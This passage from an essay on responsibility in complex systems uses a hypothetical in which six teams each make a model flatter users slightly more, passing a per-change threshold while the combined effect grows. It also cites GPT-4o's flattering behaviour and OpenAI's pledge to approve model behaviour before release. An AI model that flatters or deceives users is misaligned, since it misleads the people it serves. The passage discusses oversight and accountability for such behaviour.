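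A harder problem is that many people may each be only slightly careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. Suppose six teams each change a model so that it flatters users in one more conversation per hundred. The company allows any change that adds fewer than two such conversations per hundred, so all six pass, and the model now flatters users in about six more conversations per hundred. No team has broken the rule, and no team's change would have done much harm alone.

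Here the main fault lies with the rule and whoever was responsible for it. Anyone who combines six changes has a reason to test the combination, and if nobody at the company had that job, the managers should have given it to someone. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o also looked harmless individually, but somebody had to decide whether to release them together. OpenAI has since promised to explicitly approve each model's behaviour before release, and to hold a model back over problems such as deception even when users like it. If it keeps that promise, it will be easier to find out who approved any later model that flatters people, and what they knew at the time.
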